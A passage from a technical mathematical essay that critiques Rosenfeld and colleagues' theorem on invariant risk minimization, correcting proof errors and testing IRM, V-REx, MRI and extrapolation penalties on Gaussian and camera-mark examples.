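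The proof of this step, Lemma D.2 in the paper, contains two errors. First, it uses $\sigma'^2d_e$ as the variance in that one direction. An isotropic Gaussian has variance $\sigma'^2$ in every direction, and $\sigma'^2d_e$ is the sum over all of them. In 100 dimensions, this makes the standard deviation ten times too large. Second, the proof misapplies the bound $\mathrm{erfc}(z)<e^{-z^2}/(\sqrt\pi z)$ from *The Complementary Error Function* (Kschischang, 2017). The normal tail beyond $x$ is $\tfrac12\mathrm{erfc}(x/\sqrt2)$, but the proof sets $z=x$ instead of $z=x/\sqrt2$. At $x=2$ its expression gives 0.005, while the true tail is 0.023.

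With both slips repaired, and $k$ the smallest of the ratios $\sigma_e^2/\sigma'^2$, the same argument gives

$$q_{\text{plane}}=\frac{2E}{\delta\sqrt{2\pi k\,d_e}}\,\exp\{-k\,d_e\,\delta^2/2\}.$$

In two or more dimensions this is smaller than the published $q$, so part 3 is true as stated, but much weaker than it needs to be.

A direct calculation, also not in the paper, gives a better estimate of the distance. Assume unit variances again, and let $c$ be the centre of one ball and $D$ the distance from $\mu'$ to $c$. The squared distance $\|z_e-c\|^2$ from a test point to $c$ has mean $d_e+D^2$ and variance $2d_e+4D^2$. The $d_e$ in the mean comes from the noise, which in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to the line from $c$ to $\mu'$ and so puts a test point further from $c$ than $\mu'$ is. The squared radius of the ball is $\epsilon d_e$, so a typical test point is outside when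 $D^2$ exceeds $(\epsilon-1)d_e$. Nearly all test points are outside once the excess reaches several standard deviations of the squared distance.

Markov's inequality turns this into a bound, much as it did for the training points. For any $s>0$,

$$\log\mathbb E\,e^{-s\|z_e-c\|^2}=-\frac{d_e}{2}\log(1+2s)-\frac{sD^2}{1+2s}\ \le\ -s(d_e+D^2)+s^2(d_e+2D^2),$$

and the best choice of $s$ gives, for $D^2>(\epsilon-1)d_e$,

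$$\mathbb P(z_e\text{ in the ball})\ \le\ e^{-m^2/2},\qquad m=\frac{D^2-(\epsilon-1)d_e}{\sqrt{2d_e+4D^2}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of standard deviations by which the mean squared distance exceeds the edge. With $d_e=100$, $\epsilon=2$ and three training environments, the published $q$ falls to 1% only at a distance of 36.5 from the nearest centre. The direct bound, summed over all six balls, falls to 1% at a distance of 14.7.

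In their talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that a test distribution "slightly different" from the training distributions is enough to make the predictor fail. Their published condition hardly supports "slightly", but the direct calculation does when there are many dimensions. It requires a shift of about $\sqrt{\epsilon-1}$ standard deviations in each dimension, and $\epsilon$ can be close to 1 when $d_e$ is large. In 10,000 dimensions with $\epsilon=1.1$, at most about four in a million training points fall outside the covered region. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations per dimension moves the mean by 40, and a ball at that distance contains at most about 0.1% of the test points, whereas the theorem's condition requires a distance of at least 105.

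The new environment also need not be unusual for the predictor's behaviour to change. Suppose the training means scatter around a common vector $m$ with variance $\tau^2$ in each dimension. Any two of them are then about $\tau\sqrt{2d_e}$ apart, and a new mean from the same distribution is about that far from each of them. It falls outside the balls when $2\tau^2$ is comfortably larger than $\epsilon-1$. By this calculation, the change can begin well inside the region where new means are likely to fall, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues place it slightly outside.

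A change of variance alone can have the same effect. The mean squared distance from a centre is $\sigma'^2d_e+D^2$, and the squared radius is $\epsilon\sigma_e^2d_e$, so most points from a test environment with $\sigma'^2$ well above $\epsilon\sigma_e^2$ lie outside the ball even when $D=0$. The published bound does not reflect this. Its $q$ grows with $\sigma'^2$ because the argument with the planes includes noise only as a way for test points to enter a ball.

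### When the ERM prediction is wrong

A predictor that agrees with ERM does well wherever ERM does well. For part 4, Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore require that ERM rely on the environmental features in training and that the test environment reverse those features' relation to the label.

Their Assumption 1 supplies the reliance. It requires a number $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, such that in every training environment

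$$\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}^\top\mu_e\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,\frac{2\|\mu_e\|^2}{\sigma_e^2}.$$

With the best coefficients for environment $e$ alone, the left-hand side would equal $2\|\mu_e\|^2/\sigma_e^2$. So in every environment, the pooled coefficients must on average move the log-odds in the right direction by at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the amount that environment's own best coefficients would. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this a natural expectation, since people use IRM when they expect ERM to do well in training and fail elsewhere. If the assumption holds for only some of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues drop the others.

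This assumption is fairly weak. It holds even in what looks like a bad case for a shared set of coefficients, where $E$ environments have unit variances and mutually orthogonal means of equal length. By symmetry, $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is then twice the average of the means, and $1-\gamma=1/E$. The assumption fails when there are only two environments and their means are exactly opposite, because the pooled coefficients are then zero. In that case ERM ignores the background, so there is no ERM failure for the hidden predictor to reproduce.

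Rosenfeld and colleagues give a more optimistic estimate, arguing that $\gamma$ is approximately zero for means scattered around a common vector $m$. With many environments and equal variances, $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is close to $2m/\sigma_e^2$, so $1-\gamma$ is about $\|m\|^2/(\|m\|^2+s^2)$, where $s$ is the typical distance of a mean from $m$. Thus $\gamma$ is close to zero only if $\|m\|$ is much larger than $s$. A few lines earlier, they treat the means as nearly orthogonal, which they call a rough approximation. Near-orthogonality requires $\|m\|$ to be much smaller than $s$. Each simplification can be reasonable, but not both for the same set of environments.

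The reversal takes the form $\mu'=-\sum_e\alpha_e\mu_e$, with coefficients large enough that, for unit variances,

$$\sum_e\alpha_e\|\mu_e\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2+|\beta_0|/2+\sigma_{\mathrm{ERM}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of the ERM-optimal log-odds given the label. If the test mean also satisfies the distance condition, the construction's error rate exceeds $0.975-q$.

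To see why, take a test point with $y=1$. The invariant features add $2\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2$ to its log-odds on average, and the environmental features add

$$\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}^\top\mu'=-\sum_e\alpha_e\,\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}^\top\mu_e\ \le\ -2(1-\gamma)\sum_e\alpha_e\|\mu_e\|^2.$$

Under the reversal condition, the right-hand side is negative enough to outweigh the contribution of the invariant features and any positive contribution from the intercept by at least $2\sigma_{\mathrm{ERM}}$. The log-odds are Gaussian with a mean at least two standard deviations below zero, so they have the wrong sign with probability at least 0.977. The construction can differ from ERM on at most a fraction $q$ of the points, which is why $q$ is subtracted.

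The displayed inequality multiplies Assumption 1 by each $\alpha_e$, which is valid only if no $\alpha_e$ is negative. The theorem allows "some set of coefficients" but should require them to be non-negative. The natural cases, in which the new background correlations are a reversed mixture of the old ones, already meet this condition.

### Three environments in 100 dimensions

A concrete case shows how the two conditions work together. Let there be 100 environmental dimensions and three training environments with means

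$$\mu_e=m+u_e,\qquad \|m\|=10,\quad \|u_e\|=3,$$

where $m,u_1,u_2,u_3$ are mutually orthogonal. All variances are 1, the labels are balanced, $\|\mu_c\|=2$ and $\epsilon=2$. The environments share a strong background correlation, $m$, and each has a small peculiarity of its own.

The optimal invariant predictor has an error rate of 2.3% in every environment, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-2$. The construction has the same error rate in training, because almost all training points lie in the covered region. The ERM-optimal coefficients are $2\bar\mu$, where $\bar\mu=m+\tfrac13(u_1+u_2+u_3)$ is the average of the three means and has squared length 103. ERM makes practically no errors in training, because the background separates the labels almost perfectly.

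If the test mean is $\mu'=-(\mu_1+\mu_2+\mu_3)$, the nearest ball centres are $-\mu_1$, $-\mu_2$ and $-\mu_3$, each $\sqrt{418}\approx20.4$ from $\mu'$. The squared distance from a test point to any one of these centres has mean 518 and standard deviation 43, while the squared radius of each ball is 200. At most about six test points in a trillion land in the covered region.

All the conditions of part 4 also hold. Assumption 1 requires $206\ge(1-\gamma)\cdot218$, so $\gamma$ can be 0.055. The reversal condition holds with 327 on the left-hand side and 26 on the right. For a test point with $y=1$, the log-odds have mean $8-618=-610$ and standard deviation 20.7, so ERM and the construction are both wrong on essentially every input.

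The published numbers don't establish this. The distance of 20.4 corresponds to $\delta=0.63$, for which the stated $q$ is 3.6. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a bound of 3.6 is uninformative, and the guaranteed error of $0.975-q$ is negative. With $q_{\text{plane}}$, which is below one in a billion here, part 4 guarantees an error rate of at least 97.5%.

The table gives the error rates for several test means. The vector $w$ has length 20 and is orthogonal to all the training means. The optimal invariant predictor would have an error rate of 2.3% in every row.

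| Test mean | Distance to nearest centre | Test points in covered region | Error of the construction | Error of ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_1$ (training) | 0 | nearly all | 2.3% | 0% |
| $-\mu_1$ | 0 | nearly all | 2.3% | 100% |
| $-1.5\,\mu_1$ | 5.2 | nearly all | 2.3% | 100% |
| $-2\,\mu_1$ | 10.4 | 37% | 64% | 100% |
| $-2.5\,\mu_1$ | 15.7 | almost none | 100% | 100% |
| $-(\mu_1+\mu_2+\mu_3)$ | 20.4 | almost none | 100% | 100% |
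| $\mu_1+\mu_2+\mu_3$ | 20.4 | almost none | 0% | 0% |
| $w$ | 22.6 | almost none | 35% | 35% |

Part 4 does not cover the last two rows. When the background correlation has the same sign as in training but is stronger, the construction beats the optimal invariant predictor because it uses that correlation. When the background varies in a direction that carried no information in training, $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}^\top z_e$ is noise with a standard deviation of 20.3, added to invariant log-odds that average only 8. The error rate then rises from 2.3% to 35%, even though no correlation has reversed.

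In this example, IRM fails even with linear featurizers. The feature $\bar\mu^\top z_e$ has the same distribution given the label in all three training environments, so its best coefficient is the same in all three. The ERM-optimal predictor therefore satisfies the exact IRM constraint, with lower risk than either the optimal invariant predictor or the construction. With enough environments, the linear result rules out this failure, but the construction still comes as close to satisfying the constraint as before, since each additional environment adds only two balls.

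### Mirror images of familiar environments

In the second row of the table, the test mean is $-\mu_1$, which exactly reverses the background correlation of the first environment. The construction does not fail on this kind of shift, which motivated IRM, and its error stays at 2.3%. ERM misclassifies nearly every point, because its log-odds for a point with $y=1$ have mean $8-206=-198$.

A test point with $y=1$ now lies in the ball around $-\mu_1$, where the training points with $y=-1$ were. The featurizer discards its background because that background is familiar from training, although from the other class. In the photographs, this is a cow in a desert like those behind the training camels, and the construction classifies it by its shape. The construction would misclassify a cow against a background unlike both the pastures and the deserts of the training set if the ERM coefficients weighted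 that background toward "camel".

The reversal condition of part 4 holds for $-\mu_1$, with 109 on the left side and 26 on the right, but the distance condition excludes it because the distance from $\mu'$ to $-\mu_1$ is zero. The informal version of the theorem, in the paper's introduction to its results, omits the distance condition. According to that version, the predictor has almost no accuracy on test distributions where the correlations are reversed. This is false for exact mirror images and for anything close to them.

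This protection depends on how much the environments differ from one another. In their linear simulation, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested on fresh environments with the means negated. In the example above, a fresh environment of the same kind has mean $m+v$, where $v$ has length 3 and is orthogonal to the other vectors. Its negation is at a squared distance of 18 from the nearest centres, well within the covered region, so the construction keeps its 2.3% error rate. If the individual parts $u_e$ and $v$ had length 10 instead, the squared distance would be 200. At most about 2% of the test points would then fall in the covered region, and the error rate would be at least 98%.

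More noise can also remove the protection, even when the test mean is exactly $-\mu_1$. In the original example, tripling the variance of the environmental features raises the typical squared distance from $-\mu_1$ to 300. More than 99% of the test points then lie outside the covered region, and the construction misclassifies nearly all of them.

### Three meanings of "no better than ERM"

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that in the nonlinear case IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve over standard Empirical Risk Minimization". This conclusion combines three claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

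Part 3 proves that the constructed predictor behaves like ERM on new environments far from the training means and from their mirror images. The corrected calculation extends this result to considerably smaller distances. But the two predictors differ at $-\mu_1$, where the construction has an error rate of 2.3% and ERM has one of 100%, so the construction is much better than ERM for some shifts that matter.

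It follows from parts 1 and 2 that the IRM objective does not exclude the hidden predictor. The objective does not exclude the optimal invariant predictor either, so a predictor with a low objective value may perform well or badly far from the training data.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) identifies settings where IRM has an advantage over empirical risk minimization. When only the distribution of the inputs changes between environments, there may be no clear winner. When the inputs include effects of the label, or variables that share an unobserved cause with it, IRM methods can converge to the desired solution at good rates. The second case applies to the Gaussian model, because its environmental features are effects of the label. But the paper also calls it crucial to identify a representation whose relation to the label is invariant, and the construction's representation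 appears invariant in any training sample of realistic size. In the Gaussian model, a guarantee for IRM at realistic sample sizes therefore needs to restrict the featurizer or keep the test environments close to the training ones.

Rosenfeld and colleagues grant that IRM would generalize if the training environments covered the space of possible environments. They expect that ERM or distributionally robust optimization would then do just as well, but they give no theorem for this. Distributionally robust optimization here means minimizing the largest risk over the training environments instead of the average.

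The optimal invariant predictor has the same risk $r$ in every environment. Robust optimization minimizes the worst-case risk over the training environments, so its solution has risk at most $r$ in each of them. Its risk is also at most $r$ in any test environment that is a mixture of training environments.

For ERM the argument guarantees only that the average risk is at most $r$. ERM can still do worse than the optimal invariant predictor in some environments, even ones covered by the training data. Suppose there are ten training environments of equal size and a single background feature, with mean 10 in nine of them and $-10$ in the tenth, and the same invariant features as before. With unlimited data and a flexible predictor, ERM adds $\log 9\approx2.2$ to the log-odds of the label that the background indicates. Its error rate is 0.5% in each of the nine environments and 7.3% in the tenth.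 The average, 1.2%, is better than the optimal invariant predictor's 2.3%, but the invariant predictor is better in the tenth environment.

In a later paper, *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) give ERM more formal support under a different standard. They study a game with many rounds. In each round, a player picks a predictor's parameters, an adversary picks a mixture of a fixed set of environments, and the player suffers the expected loss on that mixture. The player can learn from earlier rounds. They measure success by regret, the player's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. They prove that ERM, or a variant with added noise, achieves the best possible worst-case regret as a function of the number of environments seen. This also holds when they model extrapolation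 by letting the mixture weights be slightly negative while still summing to one.

These results assume that the loss is strongly convex in the parameters, which rules out deep networks, and that environments reweight a fixed set, which rules out new background means like those in the table. Regret is also summed over rounds, so in the example with ten environments it would compare ERM with the best single predictor for the whole sequence. If the adversary played each environment equally often, that predictor would itself produce the 7.3% result in the tenth. Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider a one-round game in which the goal is to minimize the worst-case loss instead of regret. The adversary's best choice in that game is always a single training environment, so the problem becomes robust optimization.

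## Other invariance penalties accept the same predictor

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the IRM penalty, and Rosenfeld and colleagues claim that their constructed predictor passes these as well. Parts 2 to 4 of their theorem describe only the predictor, so they hold for any training objective. Part 1, which bounds the penalty, needs a new proof for each replacement.

### Equal risks in every environment

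Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which penalizes differences between the environments' risks:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac1E\sum_e R^e(\Phi,\beta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(\Phi,\beta)\big).$$

A predictor that relies on background colour has a lower risk where colour is more reliable, so unequal risks suggest that a predictor uses unstable features. Equalizing the risks can mean raising the risk in the easiest environment. Krueger and colleagues tested this approach, called V-REx, on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label in training, but with the correlation reversed at test. V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 17.1% for ERM. The best possible accuracy without using colour is 75%.

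The Gaussian model suits V-REx, because the optimal invariant predictor has the same risk $r$ in every environment and so pays no penalty. (V-REx does poorly where some environments are inherently noisier than others.) The Rosenfeld construction pays almost none. Let $m_e\le p$ be the probability that a point from environment $e$ falls outside the covered region. Because that region is symmetric about the origin, the error rate among the points inside is still $r$. The points outside add between 0 and $m_e$ to the total. The construction's error rate in environment $e$ therefore satisfies

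$$(1-p)\,r\ \le\ R^e\ \le\ (1-p)\,r+p.$$

Numbers in an interval of length $p$ have variance at most $p^2/4$, which they reach when half are at each end. Rosenfeld and colleagues give this bound in Appendix E.2 of their paper but omit the symmetry step. Without that step, each risk could differ from $r$ by up to $p$ in either direction, and the bound would be $p^2$. In the running example with 100 environmental dimensions, $p^2/4$ is $3.5\times10^{-12}$.

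The appendix covers only the error rate, but networks usually train on the logistic loss. That loss is unbounded, so a few confident mistakes outside the covered region could in principle make the risks very unequal. Ruling this out requires a limit on how large the log-odds become there. The logistic loss changes by at most as much as the log-odds do, so if $r$ now stands for the logistic risk of the optimal invariant predictor,

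$$|R^e-r|\ \le\ \mathbb E_e\big[\mathbf 1\{z_e\notin\mathcal B\}\,|\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}^\top z_e|\big]\ \le\ pL,$$

$$L=\|\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}\|\ \max_e\Big(\|\mu_e\|+\sigma_e\sqrt{\epsilon d_e+\tfrac{2\epsilon}{\epsilon-1}}\Big).$$

The variance is then at most $p^2L^2$. If $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ has length 4, as it would for a single environment of the running example, $L$ is about 65 and the variance is below $6\times10^{-8}$. This bound depends on the length of $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}$, unlike the bound on the IRM penalty. A predictor whose log-odds grew fast enough away from the training data could have an infinite logistic risk, but ERM would rule it out too.

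As with IRM, any reduction in average risk is of order $p$ while the penalty is of order $p^2$, so a construction that does reduce the risk also lowers the penalized training objective unless $\lambda$ is enormous. Rosenfeld and colleagues also list a variant that penalizes the square root of the variance. That penalty is of order $p$, like the reduction in risk, so with infinite data a $\lambda$ that is large but not enormous can make the penalty outweigh the reduction.

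V-REx can fail without any such construction when there are at most $d_e$ environments. If the environmental means are linearly independent and the variances are equal, the feature $p^\top z_e$ from the linear case (where $p$ is a vector) has the same distribution given the label in every training environment. Adding it lowers every training risk by the same amount. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that V-REx selects the resulting predictor over the optimal invariant one for every $\lambda$, including $\lambda = \infty$.

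Krueger and colleagues prove that, for linear models with squared loss, equal risks across three distinct interventions on each input variable identify the causal coefficients. They also prove a theorem that allows nonlinear predictors, but it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs. For each input $x$, these include an environment that always produces $x$, so no input is unfamiliar.

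### Equal average outputs for each label

A penalty of another kind conditions on the label. IRM with an unrestricted classifier compares the expected label given the predictor's output. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, swap the two and ask for

$$\mathbb E_e[o\mid y]=\mathbb E_{e'}[o\mid y],$$

where $o$ is the output. They call this MRI, for "mirror reflected IRM". Their practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that $\mathbb E_e[o\,y]$ be equal across environments. It compares the environments directly, whereas IRMv1 gives each environment an equation of its own, involving averages that may themselves change between environments.

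For linear predictors this works well. Write $o=w_c^\top z_c+w_e^\top z_e$. The average of $z_c\,y$ is the same everywhere, so the constraint reduces to

$$w_e^\top\big(\mathbb E_e[z_e\,y]-\mathbb E_{e'}[z_e\,y]\big)=0.$$

With more than $d_e$ environments in general position, these differences span the whole space, so $w_e$ must be zero. The proof does not assume Gaussian noise or binary labels, but it does require the label distribution to be the same in every environment. In the Gaussian model, $\mathbb E_e[z_e\,y]$ equals $\mu_e$ and does not depend on the variances, so MRI-v1 rejects the one-dimensional counterexample to IRM's threshold.

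Huh and Baidya don't prove a theorem for nonlinear problems, which they say is difficult, and test the method on images instead. Each image in their Shape-Texture data combines a coarse wave pattern (the shape) with a fine one (the texture). The shape's orientation matches the label 75% of the time and is otherwise random. The texture's orientation matches 100% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and is random at test. On the classification version, MRI-v1 reached 86% accuracy at test, as good as a network trained on data with uninformative texture, while ERM reached 50%.

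This is good evidence that MRI-v1 can handle a changed correlation, but the test contains no unfamiliar inputs. A fifth of the textures in the second training environment are random, so every combination of shape and texture at test also occurs in training. A predictor that fails only on unfamiliar inputs would have passed. On two collections of photographs, MRI-v1 was no more accurate than ERM (71% against 75% on VLCS, and 36% against 39% on Terra Incognita). Huh and Baidya say that both MRI and IRM need substantial overlap between the environments' supports, which these collections lack.

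The Rosenfeld construction comes very close to satisfying the MRI condition. Its average log-odds given the label are

$$\mathbb E_e[s\mid y]=\mathbb E[s_c\mid y]+\mathbb E_e\big[\mathbf 1\{z_e\notin\mathcal B\}\,\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}^\top z_e\mid y\big].$$

The first term is the same in every environment and the second is at most $pL$ in absolute value. Two environments can therefore differ by at most $2pL$, about 0.0005 in the running example, and a squared penalty makes this smaller.

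A nonlinear featurizer can also satisfy the MRI condition exactly while using the background on ordinary training inputs. Take one environmental feature $z$ with variance 1 and mean 1 in one environment and 1.5 in the other (for $y=1$), and let

$$h(z)=z-0.129\,z^3.$$

A normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance 1 has third moment $\mu^3+3\mu$, so in both environments $h$ has mean 0.48 given $y=1$ and $-0.48$ given $y=-1$ (the environments match exactly when the coefficient is $4/31$). Adding a small multiple of $h$ to the log-odds of the optimal invariant predictor lowers the logistic risk and still satisfies the MRI condition. In a new environment with mean 3, where the background is correlated with the label in the same direction as before but more strongly, $h$ has mean $-1.6$ given $y=1$ and pushes predictions toward the wrong label. Adding more training environments doesn't prevent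 this. If their means are positive and distinct, including one more odd power of $z$ in $h$ for each added environment is enough to make the mean of $h$ given $y$ the same in all of them. The counting argument behind the linear theorem fails because there is no limit on the number of nonlinear features.

### Why the choice of penalty matters so little

Rosenfeld and colleagues say that the argument for V-REx gives similar results for the other objectives, without working them out. A general argument covers most of them at once. Let $f$ and $g$ be two predictors that agree except on a set $A$ of inputs, and suppose that $A$ has probability at most $p$ in every training environment. Draw an example $(x,y)$ from environment $e$ and give the same $x$ to both. The pairs $(f(x),y)$ and $(g(x),y)$ are identical unless $x$ lies in $A$, so for every event $S$,

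$$\big|\mathbb P_e\{(f(x),y)\in S\}-\mathbb P_e\{(g(x),y)\in S\}\big|\ \le\ \mathbb P_e(x\in A)\ \le\ p.$$

The largest such difference over all events is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If a criterion depends on the predictor only through these distributions, one per environment, and is continuous in this distance, its scores for $f$ and $g$ approach each other as $p$ goes to zero. When $p=0$, the scores are equal even if the criterion is not continuous. For criteria computed from features, the same proof works with $\Phi(x)$ in place of the prediction.

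Most penalties are continuous functions of a few averages. If the averaged quantity lies in an interval of length $M$, its average changes by at most $Mp$. An unbounded quantity needs an extra condition, as the logistic loss did. A bound on its mean square is enough, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the change in the average to at most $\sqrt p$ times the root mean square of the difference between $f$ and $g$.

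This argument can fail for a discontinuous criterion, such as the exact IRM constraint or a penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues tried and rejected, the distance between $\beta$ and each environment's own best classifier. For the constructed featurizer, environment $e$'s best coefficients on the environmental outputs are $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, however rarely those outputs differ from zero. The distance from $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ to these coefficients does not shrink with $p$, so with infinite data this penalty would detect the construction.

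But the designer can make the distance arbitrarily small by scaling the environmental outputs up and their coefficients down, much as rescaling can shrink the IRM penalty. In a finite sample with no points outside the covered region, all coefficients on those outputs are equally good, so there is no single best set to measure the distance from.

### Mixtures with negative weights

V-REx grew out of a more ambitious idea. Distributionally robust optimization protects against mixtures of the training environments, and Krueger and colleagues wanted to protect against more extreme shifts in the same directions. Their minimax version, MM-REx, therefore allows negative weights:

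$$\max_{\sum_e\alpha_e=1,\ \alpha_e\ge\alpha_{\min}}\ \sum_e\alpha_eR^e=(1-E\alpha_{\min})\max_eR^e+\alpha_{\min}\sum_eR^e.$$

The maximum puts the smallest allowed weight on every environment except the one with the highest risk. For two environments with risks of 0.2 and 0.3, and $\alpha_{\min}=-1$, the weights are $-1$ and 2 and the extrapolated risk is 0.4. Because risk is linear in the data distribution, this is the risk under $2P_2-P_1$, which may assign negative probability to some inputs.

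*Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) objects that V-REx does not follow from this framework and that it is unclear how MM-REx finds invariant predictions. The two methods are closely related, at least with two environments, because the MM-REx objective then equals the average risk plus $(\tfrac12-\alpha_{\min})\,|R^1-R^2|$ and V-REx penalizes the square of the same difference.

On Colored MNIST, extrapolation can reach the test environment. Colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% at test. Weighting the training environments by $-7$ and 8 gives $-7\times10\%+8\times20\%=90\%$. Nothing else differs between the environments, so the weighted combination is exactly the test distribution. This works because the test set contains the same kinds of images as the training sets, in different proportions.

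New backgrounds are another matter. In the Gaussian model, the combination $2P_2-P_1$ is not a Gaussian centred at $2\mu_2-\mu_1$. It has the old bumps at $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ (and at their mirror images), with negative weight on the first, and almost nothing at $2\mu_2-\mu_1$ if that point is far from both. In general, if every training environment gives a set $S$ probability zero, then

$$\sum_e\alpha_eP_e(S)=0$$

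for all weights, positive or negative. No reweighting of pasture and desert photographs produces a beach.

For Gaussian environments the sum is not exactly zero, but the points outside the covered region make a noticeable difference only if the weights are of order $1/p$. With $E$ environments and a minimum weight of $-a$, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most $1+2a(E-1)$. The optimal invariant predictor has extrapolated error rate $r$ for any weights that sum to one, and the construction's rate differs from $r$ by at most $p\,(1+2a(E-1))$. With three environments and $a=10$, this bound is 0.00015 in the running example.

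Yoshida and Slavakis, in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), extrapolate the IRMv1 penalty instead of the risk. That penalty squares an average, so it is not linear in the data distribution. They therefore square the gradient for each example before averaging:

$$J_e(\Phi)=\mathbb E_e\Big[\big|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,\ell(w\,\Phi(x),y)\big|^2\Big].$$

Gradients of opposite sign cancel in the original penalty but not in $J_e$, which is at least as large by Jensen's inequality. The method then either maximizes $\sum_e\alpha_eJ_e$ over weights that may be negative, or penalizes the sum of the $J_e$ together with their variance. The drawback is that $J_e$ is positive even for the optimal invariant predictor whenever the labels are noisy.

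Yoshida and Slavakis describe the extrapolated mixtures as "pseudo-unseen environments" that require no new data. The mixtures combine the training environments in new proportions, which may explain gains on problems like Colored MNIST, but they contain no new inputs. On inputs outside the covered region, $J_e$ depends on the squared log-odds, whose average there is moderate, so the construction's $J_e$ differs from that of the optimal invariant predictor by an amount of order $p$. In Yoshida and Slavakis's experiments, the weights go no lower than $-1$ for images and $-10$ for small regressions. With three training environments and a minimum weight of $-1$, the absolute values of the weights add up to 5, so extrapolation multiplies the largest possible difference by 5.

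## When the input reveals its environment, the ERM solution passes the test

The predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues construct uses unstable features only away from the training data. But if each input shows which environment it came from, a predictor can use unstable features on every training input and still satisfy the exact IRM constraint, even with infinite data and an infinite $\lambda$. Clues to the environment are probably common in real data. A camera may print a date in the corner of an image, and a hospital's scanner may have its own typical contrast. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* cites a finding that models trained to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs relied on the source of the image rather than on the lungs.

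### The construction and its proof

Code the label as 0 or 1, and suppose that some function $e(x)$ correctly names the environment of every training input. Let the featurizer output the label probability that is correct in that environment:

$$h(x)=\mathbb P_{e(x)}(Y=1\mid X=x).$$

The classifier passes this number on unchanged. In environment $e$, $h(X)$ equals $\mathbb E_e[Y\mid X]$ by definition. Averaging over all the inputs with the same output $t$ gives

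$$\mathbb E_e[Y\mid h(X)=t]=\mathbb E_e\big[\,\mathbb E_e[Y\mid X]\,\big|\,h(X)=t\big]=t.$$

The right-hand side does not mention $e$, so the expected label given the output is the same in every environment, and the constraint holds.

For IRMv1 with logistic loss, the featurizer outputs the log-odds $s=\log\frac{h}{1-h}$ instead. The gradient in environment $e$ is

$$\mathbb E_e\big[(h(X)-Y)\,s(X)\big]=\mathbb E_e\big[(h(X)-\mathbb E_e[Y\mid X])\,s(X)\big]=0,$$

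provided that the average exists. With squared loss, $h$ takes the place of $s$ and the result is the same.

Only one environment can produce a given $x$, so the label probability in the pooled data is that environment's probability, $h(x)$. This means no predictor has a lower pooled log loss or squared loss than $h$, and any predictor that differs from it on a noticeable share of the training inputs has a higher risk. Since $h$ also has zero penalty, it solves the IRM problem for every $\lambda$. IRM and unrestricted ERM therefore have the same solution. The predictor $h$ also solves the robust optimization problem, because it has the lowest possible risk in each environment.

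Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, made the closest published argument. They argue that a network can get around the constraint by learning features whose values never coincide across environments. Their main example is a featurizer that outputs only the environment's name. This helps prediction when label frequencies differ between environments, as in their training data, where 90% of the labels are 1 in one environment and 10% in the other. The construction above also works when the label frequencies are equal. The environment's name alone then gives no information about the label, but it helps determine how much weight to give the other features. The proof and the camera example below are not in their paper.

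### Two cameras

Suppose two cameras take the same number of photographs, half of cows and half of camels. Each photograph has two cues, shape and background, which are independent given the label. Shape indicates the right animal in 75% of each camera's photographs. Background indicates the right animal in 90% of camera A's photographs and 80% of camera B's.

Kamath and colleagues analyse a problem with the same percentages but no mark. They find only two invariant predictors, a constant and one that uses shape alone, and IRM selects the one that uses shape, as intended. A predictor that uses background alone is not invariant, because a green background means a 90% chance of a cow in camera A and an 80% chance in camera B.

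Now let each camera leave a readable mark. For a green background, the featurizer outputs 0.9 if it finds A's mark and 0.8 if it finds B's. For a sandy one it outputs 0.1 or 0.2. Each of these four numbers occurs in one camera only, and is correct there, so background alone satisfies the constraint. Its log loss in camera A is

$$-0.9\ln0.9-0.1\ln0.1\approx0.325,$$

and in camera B it is 0.500. The mean is 0.41, against 0.56 for shape alone, so IRM prefers the background to the shape whatever the value of $\lambda$. The full ERM solution uses both cues and the mark. Its mean log loss is 0.35, and where the two cues disagree it sides with the background.

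The penalty increases the benefit of reading the mark. Under ERM, reading the mark lowers the best achievable log loss from 0.354 to 0.346, a very small gain. Under the IRM constraint, the best predictor that ignores the mark uses only shape, so reading the mark lowers the loss from 0.562 to 0.346, a gain about 25 times as large.

Adding more cameras doesn't help if each has its own mark. Even if the training set included a camera with reversed backgrounds, the featurizer would output 0.1 for a green background with that camera's mark and keep using the background everywhere.

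Suppose instead that a third camera, C, appears only at test, and its backgrounds indicate the right animal 10% of the time. If C is the same model as A and leaves the same mark, the background predictor treats its photographs as A's and is wrong on 90% of them. Its log loss is 2.08, compared with 0.69 for always answering 0.5. If C leaves a mark of its own, the training data do not determine the predictor's output. A featurizer that reads the new mark as A's or B's is again wrong 90% of the time, whereas one that uses shape for unknown marks is wrong 25% of the time.

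### How clear the mark has to be

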